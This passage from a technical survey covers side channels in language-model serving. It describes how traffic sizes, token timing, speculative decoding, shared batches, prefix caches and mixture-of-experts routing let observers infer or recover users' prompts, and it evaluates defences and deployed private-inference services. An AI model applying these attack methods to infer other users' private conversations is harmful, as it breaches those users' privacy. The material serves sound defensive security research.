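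A provider's padding may not reach the user, however. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of deploying a language model and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that large vendors such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves. Many other applications call a vendor's model through an API. The vendor's padding then protects only the connection between the vendor and the application's server. That server removes the padding and often streams the answer to the user one token at a time.

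To measure the difference, the researchers trained classifiers to sort medical and legal conversations into ten topics. The classifiers were right 73% of the time for medical conversations and 81% for legal ones when they used GPT-4o's API traffic, and 92% and 89% of the time when they used traffic from a chatbot built on the same model. The researchers also tried to reconstruct whole conversations and report recovering about 70% of the information on average. They built the prompts from structured datasets and assumed that the observer could query the same application, so ordinary conversations may be harder to recover. The survey may also describe OpenAI's API as it was before the August 2025 fix.

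In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (September 2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues ran ten open models on their own server, without padding, and tried to sort prompts into six categories such as code generation and summarisation. Using only the traffic from the model to the user, which excludes the length of the prompt, they were right 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Accuracy was still 59% without the packet-size features and 60% without the timing features, so a defence has to hide both packet sizes and timing.

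The traffic of AI agents also reveals what kind of task they are doing. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded the traffic of teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, such as fixing software bugs and analysing contracts. They could identify the kind of task from a single agent's traffic 66.5% to 78% of the time, depending on how the team was organised.

### Speculative decoding and early exit

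With speculative decoding, the number of tokens per step also depends on the text. The main model accepts the drafted tokens in order until it rejects one, then supplies the next token itself. If it accepts the first two of four drafted tokens, the step produces three tokens. Jones, Yuan and Maffeis (2026), in *Speedbumps*, write the number of tokens per step as $A = L+1$, where $L$ is the number of drafted tokens accepted.

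Suppose the draft has four tokens, and the model accepts each with probability $a$ if it accepted the ones before. The expected number of tokens per step is then

$$E[A] = 1 + a + a^2 + a^3 + a^4.$$

This is 4.1 tokens for predictable text with $a=0.9$ and 1.9 for less predictable text with $a=0.5$, so the predictable text appears about twice as fast.

Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, examined which ways of speeding up a model make its response time depend on the input. Quantization and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, speed up every input alike, but speculative decoding and similar methods speed up some inputs more than others. In tests of five such methods on open models, an observer could use the timing of encrypted messages to tell requests for medical advice from requests for coding help 89.5% to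 99.8% of the time after several exchanges.

They also found signs of the same techniques in commercial services. In June 2023, GPT-4 took as long to count from 1 to 100 as to write the same amount of a difficult program. By April 2024, GPT-4 Turbo was twice as fast on easy requests. On the ChatGPT website, an attacker could use the timing and sizes of the messages to tell medical questions from programming ones about 80% of the time after a single answer. Such an attack needs frequent retraining. For GPT-3.5, a classifier trained on the first day suddenly dropped to chance accuracy after about a month, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model.

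Grouping tokens did not prevent the attack. Anthropic's servers sometimes put several of Claude 3 Opus's tokens in one packet, and at first Carlini and Nasr could tell two known prompts apart only 60% of the time. But each token came with about 150 bytes of formatting, so the packet's size revealed how many tokens it held. After Carlini and Nasr corrected for the grouping, they could tell the prompts apart every time.

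In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) used the number of tokens per step directly. They asked models 50 medical questions, recorded the packet sizes, and trained a classifier to identify each question. When the models sampled with little randomness, the classifier was right 78% to 100% of the time for four speculative methods, against 2% for guessing. When the user rephrased the questions, accuracy fell to between 19% and 40% for the three methods tested.

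Padding every token to the same size, the usual fix for the token-length attack, does not stop this one. When Wei and colleagues tried it, the classifier still identified about 80% of the questions for one method and 40% to 50% for another, because a step that produces three tokens still sends three times as much data as a step that produces one.

The model behind DeepSeek's chatbot predicts several tokens at a time, and Zhang, Wu and colleagues could identify the medical topic 73% of the time just from the number of tokens that arrived together. For GPT-4o's API, the same method was right only 11% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten topics, because the API's packets almost always held exactly two tokens.

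The complete fix is to pad each step's output to its largest possible size. Wei and colleagues padded to 1,024 bytes, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to between 2% and 4%. They reported a 230-fold increase in data, but that counts only the text, which is often much smaller than the formatting around it. Zhang, Wu and colleagues report, for example, that DeepSeek adds 102 bytes of formatting per token in its chatbot and 264 in its API. With that much formatting, total traffic would grow only about 5 to 11 times.

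Combining 20 steps into one message was less effective. For the method that drafts tokens by looking up existing text, the classifier was still right 52% of the time, and the user waited longer between pieces of the answer.

Early exit, where a model skips its remaining layers once it can predict the next token with high confidence, creates the same problem within a single token. Carlini and Nasr list a related method, Mixture of Depths, among those whose timing depends on the data, though they had no public implementation to test. If easy tokens use only 20 of a model's 32 layers, they arrive sooner than hard ones, and a host that counts GPU kernels may see exactly where the model stopped. Running all 32 layers for every token would hide this but give up the time saved.

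### Rounding the length up

A service can hide the exact length of an answer by bucketing, which means padding it to one of a fixed set of lengths. If the service pads every answer to a 4,096-token limit, the length reveals nothing, but a 400-token answer becomes 10.24 times as long. Padding to the next power of two instead brings that answer to 512 tokens, or 1.28 times its original length. There are 13 powers of two from 1 to 4,096, so the padded length reveals at most $\log_2 13$, or about 3.7 bits, per answer.

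Other choices of bucket give different trade-offs:

| Public lengths | Number of lengths | Maximum leak (bits) | Padded length of a 400-token answer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every length | 4,096 | 12 | 400 | 1.00 times |
| Multiples of 64 | 64 | 6 | 448 | 1.12 times |
| Powers of two | 13 | 3.7 | 512 | 1.28 times |
| Powers of two from 256 | 5 | 2.3 | 512 | 1.28 times |
| Powers of four | 7 | 2.8 | 1,024 | 2.56 times |
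| Only the limit | 1 | 0 | 4,096 | 10.24 times |

Starting the padded lengths at 256 tokens reduces the leak without adding further padding to long answers, but it pads a 10-token answer to 25.6 times its length. With powers of two, a long answer is padded to at most just under twice its length, which happens when that length is slightly above a power of two.

The maximum leak limits what an observer learns on average, but a rare length can reveal more. If only one answer in 1,000 exceeds 2,048 tokens, seeing such an answer gives the observer about 10 bits of information. A small leak can also reveal a simple secret. If a model refuses a request in 30 tokens but would answer it in 400, the padded lengths are 32 and 512, so the observer learns whether it refused.

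The leak grows with every answer. After $m$ answers, there are $13^m$ possible sequences of padded lengths, so the observer can learn up to $3.7m$ bits, or 37 bits after ten answers. The leak is usually smaller than this because the lengths of answers in the same conversation are related. In the translation experiments, which used exact token counts rather than padded lengths, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie identified the target language for the Tower model 48% of the time from one translation, 66% from ten and 82.5% from 50.

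A service could avoid this accumulation by letting the user choose one public length for the whole conversation and padding every answer to it. The observer would learn the chosen length but nothing more from later answers. The service would have to cut off any answer that was too long, or continue it in the next reply.

### Releasing tokens at a fixed pace

Rounding the length leaves the pace visible. Carlini and Nasr propose sending exactly one token every $1/r$ seconds. If the next token is not ready, the service sends an empty message, and if several are ready, the extra ones wait. All messages must also be the same size, or an observer could tell the empty ones from the real ones.

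In estimates based on response times measured for GPT-4o, sending a message every 10 milliseconds caused almost no delay but increased traffic by 50% to 300%. Sending one every 80 milliseconds increased traffic by less than 10% but added 4 to 13 milliseconds of delay per token.

The right rate depends on the model. If a model needs 20 milliseconds per token on average, a service that releases one every 80 milliseconds takes about 32 seconds instead of 8 to deliver 400 tokens. Users also won't see the speedup from speculative decoding unless the fixed pace is close to the model's faster speed, and at that pace many messages will be empty whenever the text is hard to predict.

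Delaying only the first token does not hide when the answer began. If a gateway holds that token for two seconds while the model continues generating, the tokens that accumulate then arrive in a burst. Mirage (Yan and Zhang) avoids this by delaying the whole stream. This preserves the gaps between later tokens, so it hides when the answer began but not how its pace varied.

A fixed pace still reveals when the answer ends, so the service has to keep sending dummy tokens until it reaches a public length. The user's software discards them after decryption. If the public lengths are powers of two, a 400-token answer needs 112 dummies to reach 512. At 20 milliseconds each, they take 2.24 seconds to send, but the user does not have to wait for them because the full answer has already appeared.

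Predictive mitigation is more flexible than a permanent fixed pace. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a mitigator that sits between a program and the outside world, predicts when each output will be ready, and holds early outputs until then. As long as the predictions are right, the timing reveals nothing. If an output is late, the mitigator switches to a new, typically slower schedule, and the observer learns only that the prediction failed and when.

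For example, suppose a service starts with one token every 20 milliseconds and doubles the interval whenever a token is late, but never more than three times. Over 400 tokens, the number of possible schedules is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{3}\binom{400}{j} = 10{,}667{,}001,$$

so the timing reveals at most 23.3 bits. Without any control, each of the 400 gaps could be either short or long, which allows up to 400 bits. If the first schedule is slow enough for almost every answer, the actual leak is close to zero.

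*Predictive mitigation of timing channels in interactive systems* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers, 2011) extended the method to services that answer requests from many clients. Its main idea was that a prediction may use any public information. A language model service could therefore use a different schedule for each model and each public prompt length without revealing anything new.

### Delaying the reply or continuing the computation

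Dummy messages from a gateway can hide the answer's length from a network eavesdropper, but the GPU still stops computing when the real answer ends. A malicious host can see this because the CPU stops launching kernels. Another customer might also notice that the GPU has become less busy. To hide the length from the host, the program inside the TEE must also keep computing after the real answer ends.

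The program does not know in advance which public length it will need. It can handle this as follows:

1. At each step, it runs the model on the latest token, whether real or dummy.
2. It keeps a secret flag that records whether the end-of-sequence token has appeared, and updates it with a conditional move.
3. If the flag is set, another conditional move replaces the new token with a dummy. The program still extends the KV cache and performs the detokenizer lookup as usual.
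4. It checks the flag only at public step numbers, such as 256 or 512, and stops there if the flag is set.

The only branch on the secret flag is in step 4, and it reveals only the public length. The dummy steps use GPU time that could have served other customers, whereas dummy messages use only bandwidth.

The two defences protect against different observers:

| What the service does | What the eavesdropper learns | What the host learns |
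|---|---|---|
| Pads every message to the same size | number and timing of messages | number and timing of steps |
| Sends equal messages at a fixed pace up to a public length | public length and pace | number and timing of real steps |
| Runs dummy steps but sends only real text | real length and pace | real length and pace |
| Does both | public length and pace | public number of steps, and any variation in their duration |

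In the third row, the host cannot tell dummy steps from real ones, but it still learns the real length because the service's network traffic passes through its machine. The dummy messages must also come from inside the TEE, because if a gateway outside the TEE adds them, the host sees the real messages before the dummy ones are added.

With speculative decoding, the number of steps depends on how predictable the text is as well as how long it is. A 400-token answer takes about 98 steps at 4.1 tokens per step and about 206 at 1.9. Padding both answers to 512 tokens on the network would hide this difference from an eavesdropper, but the host would still see different numbers of steps. The service would have to round up the number of steps as well, to 128 and 256 in this example, and those values would still reveal that one answer was more predictable. To hide that, the service could run the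 same number of steps for every answer of a given public length, but that number would have to be large enough for the least predictable text, and speculative decoding would then save no computation.

The system could instead hide from the host which kernel launches are real, as Telekine does with its fixed-rate stream, so that the GPU need not run full dummy steps. This works only if the host has no other way to tell that the GPU is idle. A host that can measure the GPU's power draw could probably tell, because a GPU uses much more power when generating text than when waiting.

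## Can requests share batches and caches without affecting each other's timing?

Requests that share batches and caches affect each other's timing on the serving systems in common use. A GPU generates text efficiently only if it works on many users' requests at once, and the work it does for one user changes how long the others wait. Padding an answer's length does not stop the request from affecting when other customers receive their tokens. This effect may be too small to detect on large commercial services, but that is because of their size rather than their software.

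### How one request slows another

A simple way to batch requests is to pad them all to the same length and run them together until the longest has finished, which wastes computation and memory, as *TurboSpec* (2024) points out. Continuous batching instead rebuilds the batch at every step:

1. The scheduler removes the requests that finished in the previous step.
2. It admits waiting requests, normally in order of arrival, until the step reaches a limit on the number of tokens.
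3. The GPU runs the model once for the whole batch. A request in the decode phase contributes one token, and a new request contributes its prompt. Many services cut a long prompt into chunks and process one chunk per step, which *SLOs-Serve* (2025) describes as a way to keep other users' answers from stalling.
4. The service sends out the new tokens and starts the next step.

All requests in a batch wait for the same step to end, so the time between each user's tokens depends on the whole batch. Suppose Alice is receiving an answer when Bob sends a prompt of 131,072 tokens. The service processes Bob's prompt in 64 chunks of 2,048 tokens, then generates a 200-token answer.

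| Steps | Work in each step | Alice's token interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | one token for Alice | 8 ms |
| 51–114 | one token for Alice, one chunk of Bob's prompt | 150 ms |
| 115–313 | one token for each | 11 ms |
| 314 onwards | one token for Alice | 8 ms |

Alice can count 64 very slow intervals and 199 slightly slow ones to work out the lengths of Bob's prompt and answer. The 150 ms is assumed, but the 8 and 11 ms are rounded from *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026). In that study, a request with 10,000 tokens of context took 11.08 ms per token when it shared the GPU with one 128,000-token request, 38.3% more than alone. When it shared the GPU with two such requests, it took 14.39 ms per token.

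Short neighbouring requests have much less effect. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) mixed eight requests of 800 tokens with 40 short ones and found a median slowdown of only 2% to 7% for the short ones.

Even a slowdown that small can reveal information. At each decode step the GPU reads the KV cache of every request in the batch, so the step time grows roughly linearly with the total cache in use. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, saw the time between tokens rise by about 7% under heavy load. They trained a model to use the token intervals of their own requests to estimate how full the GPU's cache memory was, and used the estimate to time a denial-of-service attack. The estimate covers all users together, so on a busy server it would not single out Bob.

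Some services run prefill and decode on separate GPUs. That would remove the 150 ms steps from Alice's timeline but not the 11 ms ones.

Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, looked for the effect in the commercial APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by sending prompts of 98,000 tokens or more and checking whether these delayed the first token of their own short requests. They found no difference beyond measurement noise, probably because a large service spreads its requests over many machines, so two particular requests seldom run on the same one. They did not measure the intervals between later tokens, where the contention in Alice's timeline would show.

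### Why a shared cache reveals other people's prompts

Many prompts begin with the same text, such as an application's instructions or a long document. A token's attention keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a service can compute them once and reuse them for every prompt that begins identically, which is called prefix caching. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, stores the keys and values in blocks of 16 tokens and reuses the longest run of blocks that matches. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that on an NVIDIA L40S with an 8-billion-parameter model, reusing 1,024 tokens saves 68 ms and reusing 4,096 saves about 300 ms.

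If all users share the cache, that saving can reveal what others have sent. Alice sends a text she suspects Bob has sent, and if the first token arrives early, she learns that someone has sent it before. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) was among the first studies of this leak, and later work recovered whole prompts piece by piece. The leak grows with the size of the model, because a larger model takes longer to process a prompt from scratch. When Yan and Zhang tried to recover a hidden token from 467 candidates with no defence in place, they succeeded 92.4% of the time on a 14-billion-parameter model and 6.2% of the time on a 1.8-billion-parameter model.

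### Separate caches

The most direct defence is to stop sharing cached blocks. The service mixes a value called a salt into the label of each block, and only requests with the same salt can match it. If every user has their own salt, Alice's request can never reuse Bob's blocks, no matter what she guesses or how many times she tries. She may still learn how busy the server is, since all the blocks usually compete for the same memory.

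The guarantee assumes that everyone who shares a salt trusts one another. Providers usually separate caches by account, but a reseller may serve many customers through one account, and a company may run several AI agents on one. In the *Isonomy* experiments, Sun and Xiao placed the observer inside the victim's account. They measured the observer's advantage, which is the probability of answering "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the probability of answering "cached" when it is not. An advantage of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the observer is always right. The upper estimate was 0.263, only slightly below the 0.285 they found with no protection.

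The slowdown from giving users separate caches depends on how much text different users have in common. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, compared three datasets. In one collection of conversations, the reuse rate was 31% from users' own earlier prompts and 9% from other people's. In a set of task prompts, it was 63%, all between users. In their tests, separate caches lengthened the time to first token by 2.3% to 8.9% for a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3% to 38.9% for a 70-billion-parameter model.

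### Selective sharing

Chu and colleagues' own system, SafeKV, shares only text that it judges harmless:

1. Each new block starts out private to the user who caused it.
2. In the background, pattern rules look for items such as phone numbers and email addresses. A small language model looks for less obvious personal information, and a larger one checks the doubtful cases.
3. If the block passes, SafeKV lets other users reuse it.
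4. A monitor watches how each shared block is used and makes it private again if the pattern looks like probing.

No request has to wait for the classification. Chu and colleagues report that the method achieves up to 2.66 times the throughput of separate caches and cuts the delay they add to the first token by up to 40.58%.

SafeKV protects a secret only if its classifiers detect it. In Yan and Zhang's tests, the token-guessing attack succeeded at most 2.0% of the time against SafeKV, compared with at most 1.0% against separate caches.

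A harder problem is that harmless text can reveal a private question. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao had a victim use a system that fetches relevant Wikipedia passages and adds them to the prompt. An observer who knew when the victim asked could identify the fetched passage, out of four, 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% at half load. The server in this test shared everything, but nothing in a Wikipedia passage would lead a classifier to mark it as sensitive.

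### Mirage

Mirage keeps the cache shared and delays replies at the gateway only when somebody appears to be guessing what the cache contains. It detects guessing by counting how many different continuations users try after the same beginning. A doctor opening a patient's record tries one or two, while an observer guessing the record's contents has to try many.

Each new continuation of a sensitive beginning adds 1 to a score, which decays by 0.5% per second. With the default settings, the first continuation passes without delay, but a second soon afterwards pushes the score past its limit. From then on, the gateway holds every reply to a request with that beginning until a target time, which is the 97th percentile of recent reply times without cached text, plus a 20% margin. A score of 2 takes about 138 seconds to fall back to the limit.

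On Llama-3-8B, an ordinary first request took 150 ms, about the same as without Mirage, and a request during an attack took 418 ms. Delaying a reply uses no GPU time, which matters most when the server is busy. Yan and Zhang had 64 users share one sensitive beginning and measured the time to first token in milliseconds:

| Defence | 8 requests per second | 16 requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 542 |
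| Mirage | 91 | 611 |
| Separate caches | 88 | 1,858 |
| SafeKV | 88 | 1,777 |

SafeKV performed almost as badly as separate caches here because it does not share sensitive text. In another test with a heavier load, Mirage sustained about 1.6 times the throughput of separate caches.

It is less clear whether Mirage should score all users together or separately. With one score for all users, 93% of legitimate requests under a popular beginning triggered the delay, and their first token took 87 ms instead of 25. In a simulation, separate scores for each user removed these false alarms. But then every account gets one guess without a delay, so an observer with a hundred accounts gets a hundred such guesses. An operator can prevent this by delaying the first guess as well, but an ordinary first request under a sensitive beginning then takes 417 ms instead of 150. Sun and Xiao calculate in *Isonomy*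 that treating every beginning as sensitive would add 1.60 seconds to the average request on their two-server system and still leave each account one undelayed guess per beginning.

### What Mirage's proof covers

Yan and Zhang call the defence provable. Their main theorem makes three assumptions:

- The beginning is already locked down, and all the observer's guesses count towards the same score.
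- Once the observer knows when the first token arrived, the gaps between later tokens add no information about the cache.
- The first-token times of cached and uncached replies have distributions that differ by at most $\delta$ in total variation, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event.

It follows that no test on the timing of one reply can have an advantage above $\delta$. The mathematics is straightforward because the third assumption contains most of the conclusion, so everything depends on how small $\delta$ is. Yan and Zhang give a bound for it:

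$$\delta \le (1-q) + \varepsilon_{\mathrm{est}} + p_{\mathrm{slow}}.$$

If the target is the 97th percentile, $1-q$ is 0.03. The other terms are the error in Mirage's estimate of uncached reply times and the probability that a cached reply misses its target because the server is busy. Both change with the load, and the proof doesn't bound either.

They therefore estimated $\delta$ by experiment. A classifier that saw 20 measurements per guess scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, and they convert this to $\delta = 2 \times 0.53 - 1 = 0.06$. They acknowledge that a classifier can only give a lower bound on the leak. This one also ran on the smallest of their three models, where the leak is weakest. Classifiers that used the gaps between tokens scored up to 0.63 on the largest model, which converts to 0.26 in the same way. Some of the excess over 0.5 may be noise, since the score counts a deviation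 in either direction as success.

In practice, Mirage reduced the success rates of three published attacks from up to 92.4% to 0.4% or less. Its provable guarantee is that the leak cannot exceed $\delta$, but the guarantee does not require $\delta$ to be close to zero.

### The saved time reaches other requests

The theorem also covers only the reply to the guess itself. Schedulers do not leave the GPU idle while requests are waiting, so if the cache saves 68 ms on one request, every request queued behind it starts 68 ms sooner. Sun and Xiao queued 16 requests behind one that reused 1,024 cached tokens, and all 16 finished 68 to 69 ms earlier.

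An observer can therefore ignore the timing of the guess and watch its own requests nearby in the queue. Sun and Xiao replayed traffic from a production service on one vLLM server, at up to half its capacity. From a single attempt, the observer could tell whether a text of 256 tokens or more was in the cache with an advantage of at least 0.98, or right about 99% of the time. They did not test this on Mirage, but it should be vulnerable if the observer's requests reach the same server, because its extra throughput comes from giving the saved GPU time to other requests.

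Random delays are a poor remedy because they had to average 9 to 16 times the time saved, or between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per reply, to reduce the observer's advantage to 0.1 on an idle server. A defence's own records can also leak. CacheSolidarity flags blocks that more than one user has accessed and restricts their reuse, and the observer could read those flags with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.

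Sun and Xiao prove that this trade-off is general. Suppose no observer can tell, with an advantage above $\varepsilon$, whether a text is in the cache. If $k$ other accounts sent that text, a user's average gain from it is at most $Rk\varepsilon$, where $R$ is the range of the quantity measured. For example, if replies time out after 10 seconds, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and one other account sent the text, sharing saves the user at most 0.1 seconds on average. With no leak, users gain nothing from each other's text and only the provider benefits, for example by using less energy.

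Isonomy, the same researchers' defence, is built for services where customers cannot detect each other's load. It treats every request as a stranger to every other, unless users choose to share, and has two modes. The prediction mode estimates when the first token would have been ready without the cached text, and holds it until about then. The execution mode reserves the GPU time that the cached text would have saved and fills it with other waiting prompts if it can. The table shows throughput on two servers, as a share of what unprotected sharing achieves:

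| Defence | Mostly continued conversations | More documents shared between accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Isonomy, prediction | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| Separate caches per account | 94.5% | 80.2% |
| Isonomy, execution | 47.7% | 51.2% |

In the conversation workload, the prediction mode delayed replies that used cached text by an average of 340 ms and other replies by 19 ms. In tests on two, four and eight servers, observers who timed their own guesses did no better than measurement noise. Isonomy does not hide the effect on other people's requests, so it depends on the negative result from the three commercial APIs also holding for the service that uses it.

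Mixture-of-experts models need an extra fix because a step's duration depends on which experts process the tokens. On one such model without this fix, the execution mode leaked with an advantage of 0.68 to 0.80.

### When one user's input changes another's answer

Sharing a batch can also change the numbers the model computes. In most mixture-of-experts models, the router chooses experts for each token. In expert-choice routing, it chooses tokens for each expert, taking the highest-scoring ones from the whole batch up to a fixed number. Suppose an expert can take two tokens and Alice's token scores 0.6. The expert processes her token if Bob's tokens score 0.9 and 0.5, but not if they score 0.9 and 0.7, so what Bob wrote may change Alice's answer.

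*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed that sharing a batch can reveal a prompt. If the observer's guess matches the victim's token, the two tie for the last place at an expert, and their order in the batch decides which one gets it. Swapping the order then changes the observer's own output. The method recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words.

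The conditions strongly favoured the observer, who had a copy of the model and decided which requests shared the batch and in what order. The model was the first two layers of Mixtral, altered to use expert-choice routing, with router weights rounded to make ties more common. The observer had only 27 possible characters to guess from. Other requests on a real service would make guessing much harder, but timing defences would not prevent it, because the information leaks through the model's answer.

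The interference disappears if tokens from different users never compete for places. Several routing rules achieve this:

- Each token picks its experts, and every expert accepts all the tokens it receives.
- Each expert has enough places for the whole batch.
- Each request has its own reserved places at every expert.
- Every expert processes every token.

Even when tokens pick their own experts, one user's requests can affect another's if each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens. Yona and colleagues cite earlier work in which one user's tokens filled the experts' places and made another user's answers worse.

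A dense model has no such competition, but its results can still vary slightly with the batch. The result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. In 32-bit arithmetic, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. GPU programs often split a long sum differently for small and large batches, because the fastest split depends on the batch size. A tiny difference can change which of two equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges.

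Batch-invariant kernels are GPU programs that add the terms of a sum in the same order for every batch size. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab described them in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). A request gets the same numbers whether it runs alone or with a hundred others, but usually more slowly, because the program can't choose the fastest way to split the work for each batch. Sun and Xiao list these kernels among the requirements for hiding cache hits completely, and note that version 0.26 of vLLM lacks them. The kernels don't stop requests from affecting each other's timing, so if Bob's request were in the batch, Alice would get the same token but 3 ms later.

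### What a non-interfering scheduler would need

To make Alice's timing independent of Bob, a scheduler would have to give up most of what makes continuous batching efficient:

- **Fixed slots.** Each place in the batch belongs to one user for an agreed period. If that user has nothing to run, the slot processes dummy tokens or stays empty. Lending it to someone else would make that person's waiting time depend on whether the owner was busy.
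- **Fixed step duration.** Every step lasts as long as the slowest batch the service allows, and the service holds all tokens until the step ends.
- **Padded context lengths.** Each slot has a public maximum context, and the step must be long enough for every slot to reach it. The GPU can read padding up to the maximum, or finish early and wait.
- **Admission at public times.** New requests start on a timetable, and each slot has a reserved share of every step for processing prompts.
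- **Separate memory.** Each slot has its own part of the KV cache, so one user's long prompt cannot push out another's data.

In the timeline above, Alice would have to receive a token every 150 ms even when Bob is absent, because any step might include a chunk of his prompt. If separate GPUs handled prefill, the interval could drop to 11 ms.

Waiting for a fixed deadline doesn't reliably hide timing differences. Sun and Xiao timed the matrix multiplications of Llama-3.1-8B and released each step's result at a fixed deadline. The GPU ran faster after an idle period, so it missed fewer deadlines just after cached text had reduced its work. With a 2% safety margin, an observer's advantage in detecting the cached text was still 0.55. A 5% margin hid the difference in one experiment but not in a repetition, where the release timer was off by about 10 microseconds depending on how long the GPU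 had been idle. Dummy work would avoid most of this problem by keeping the GPU busy, but it would waste energy.

No one appears to have built a scheduler with all these properties for language models. Sun and Xiao looked for systems that adapt classical defences, such as predictive mitigation, to hide cache hits in language model serving, and found none. They describe one on paper, in which the server computes the schedule it would use if no user could reuse another's text, and releases every token at the scheduled time. They prove that this design leaks nothing about the cache on a single server, given batch-invariant kernels, exact release times and a limit that step durations never exceed. But the schedule still depends on other users' prompt lengths and arrival times, so Alice could tell that Bob was using the server.

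*Token Latency Fairness* (Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest working system, FairInference, which was built for the different purpose of protecting ordinary users from a neighbour who floods the server. FairInference aims to deliver each token at most $\delta$ later than the token would arrive if the user had a fair share of the GPU, where the operator chooses $\delta$. In the paper's test, the time to first token was 66 times as long with SGLang, an ordinary serving program, as with FairInference. FairInference limits how much Bob can delay Alice, but within that limit her timing still depends on him. With $\delta$ set to one second, the scheduler can meet its target without removing a difference of 3 ms.

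## What do deployed private-inference services hide?

Several large companies run language models inside TEEs or similar hardware so that their own staff cannot read users' data. Apple runs Private Cloud Compute on its own chips and, since 2026, on Intel TDX machines with NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres. Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing, which summarises WhatsApp messages, both use AMD's confidential virtual machines for CPU work. Google runs the models on its own TPUs, and Meta on NVIDIA H100s. The companies describe in detail how they encrypt data and prove which software is running, but have published much less about message lengths, timing and access patterns.

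### Message lengths

Google did not pad messages when the security firm NCC Group reviewed Private AI Compute in 2025. In the review's public summary, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) note that anyone who sees the encrypted traffic can work out the lengths of the request and the response. They consider this leak small and usually not exploitable by itself, but advise applications with especially sensitive requests to add padding before encryption. Google's own technical brief, *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), does not mention padding, timing or side channels.

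Meta's replies had the same gap. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), an audit by Trail of Bits, describes how insiders could exploit it by deploying a model trained to give very long replies, full of invisible characters, whenever a message contained certain keywords. They could then spot those replies by their size.

The auditors rated the problem low-severity and suggested a padding scheme called Padmé, which rounds a length up so that only its leading binary digits vary. Between 1,024 and 2,048 bytes it allows only multiples of 64, so a reply of 1,800 bytes becomes 1,856. This hides small differences in length, but it would not stop the insiders, because their model's replies would still be much longer than the rest. Hess and colleagues also suggested a strict maximum length, which would limit the signal. Padding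 every reply to that maximum would remove the signal. Meta agreed that the impact was low and left the issue unresolved, but said it would keep hardening this part of the system.

Meta does hide some lengths inside the service. According to its white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026), the company cannot observe the size of the traffic between the program that coordinates a request and any models that classify the user's messages. That size might otherwise reveal how a model had classified the messages.

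### Timing

Google and Meta both send requests through relays run by other companies, so their own servers do not learn the user's network address. Timing can undo some of this protection. A user of Google's Private AI Compute first contacts one server for an anonymous token, then sends the request to another. If nobody else is connecting at that moment, Google could match the two connections. Users with unusual habits, such as regularly uploading large documents, are also easier to match.

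Anderson and colleagues rated this a medium risk that would be difficult to exploit. Google replied that the service has enough simultaneous users to make the matching difficult. The auditors understood that Google was also developing a fix. The finding concerns who sent a request, but timing can also reveal something about its content. For example, a request that follows a phone call may be for a summary of the call.

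Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), which first set out the company's threat model, mentions side channels only as a risk of logging and debugging. It does not discuss timing or message lengths.

### Access patterns

AMD excludes cache attacks such as Prime+Probe from the threat model of its confidential virtual machines. In Prime+Probe, the host fills part of the cache with its own data, then checks which of that data the guest has displaced. Meta acknowledges this exclusion in its white paper and says "compensating controls" and, in some cases, software design can address such attacks.

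Meta's auditors identified the tokenizer as a possible leak in a February 2025 review, nine months before Intel and the providers learned of TDXRay. One of their 28 findings is titled "LLM tokenization may leak user data via cache side channels". Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a summary of the findings, rates it informational, the lowest level. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that Meta fully resolved 16 findings before launch, partly resolved four and deliberately left eight unresolved, all of low or informational severity. Hess and colleagues recommended further reviews of side channels as the system matured.

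Meta relies on NVIDIA's confidential mode for GPUs, which locks the performance counters. These counters can reveal a model's active experts. The links between H100 GPUs are unencrypted, but Meta argues that their high speed and the lack of commercial tapping equipment reduce the risk.

Google's security goal covers the most important observer here, a rogue administrator. According to Anderson and colleagues, such an administrator should not be able to obtain private data even by abusing control of the hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines. The administrator could also try to trace a guest's memory accesses, but AMD excludes these attacks, Google does not discuss them in its brief, and NCC Group's review did not cover the AMD platform. In the brief, Google also does not specify whether it tokenizes prompts in an AMD virtual machine or on the TPU platform, so it is unclear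 how exposed the tokenizer is.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company does not rely solely on confidential computing to stop side-channel attacks by a privileged host. Apple also treats the host's firmware and operating system as part of the trusted system, publishes the software for inspection and allows nobody privileged access. The tokenizer may still leak, but the approved host software should contain nothing that records the leak. An intruder who took over that software through a bug could still record it.

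Apple does not discuss message lengths or reply timing in this announcement, and promises a fuller security guide later in the year. Apple (2026) published an audit report on controls over the system that provisions Private Cloud Compute's machines, not on what inference leaks.

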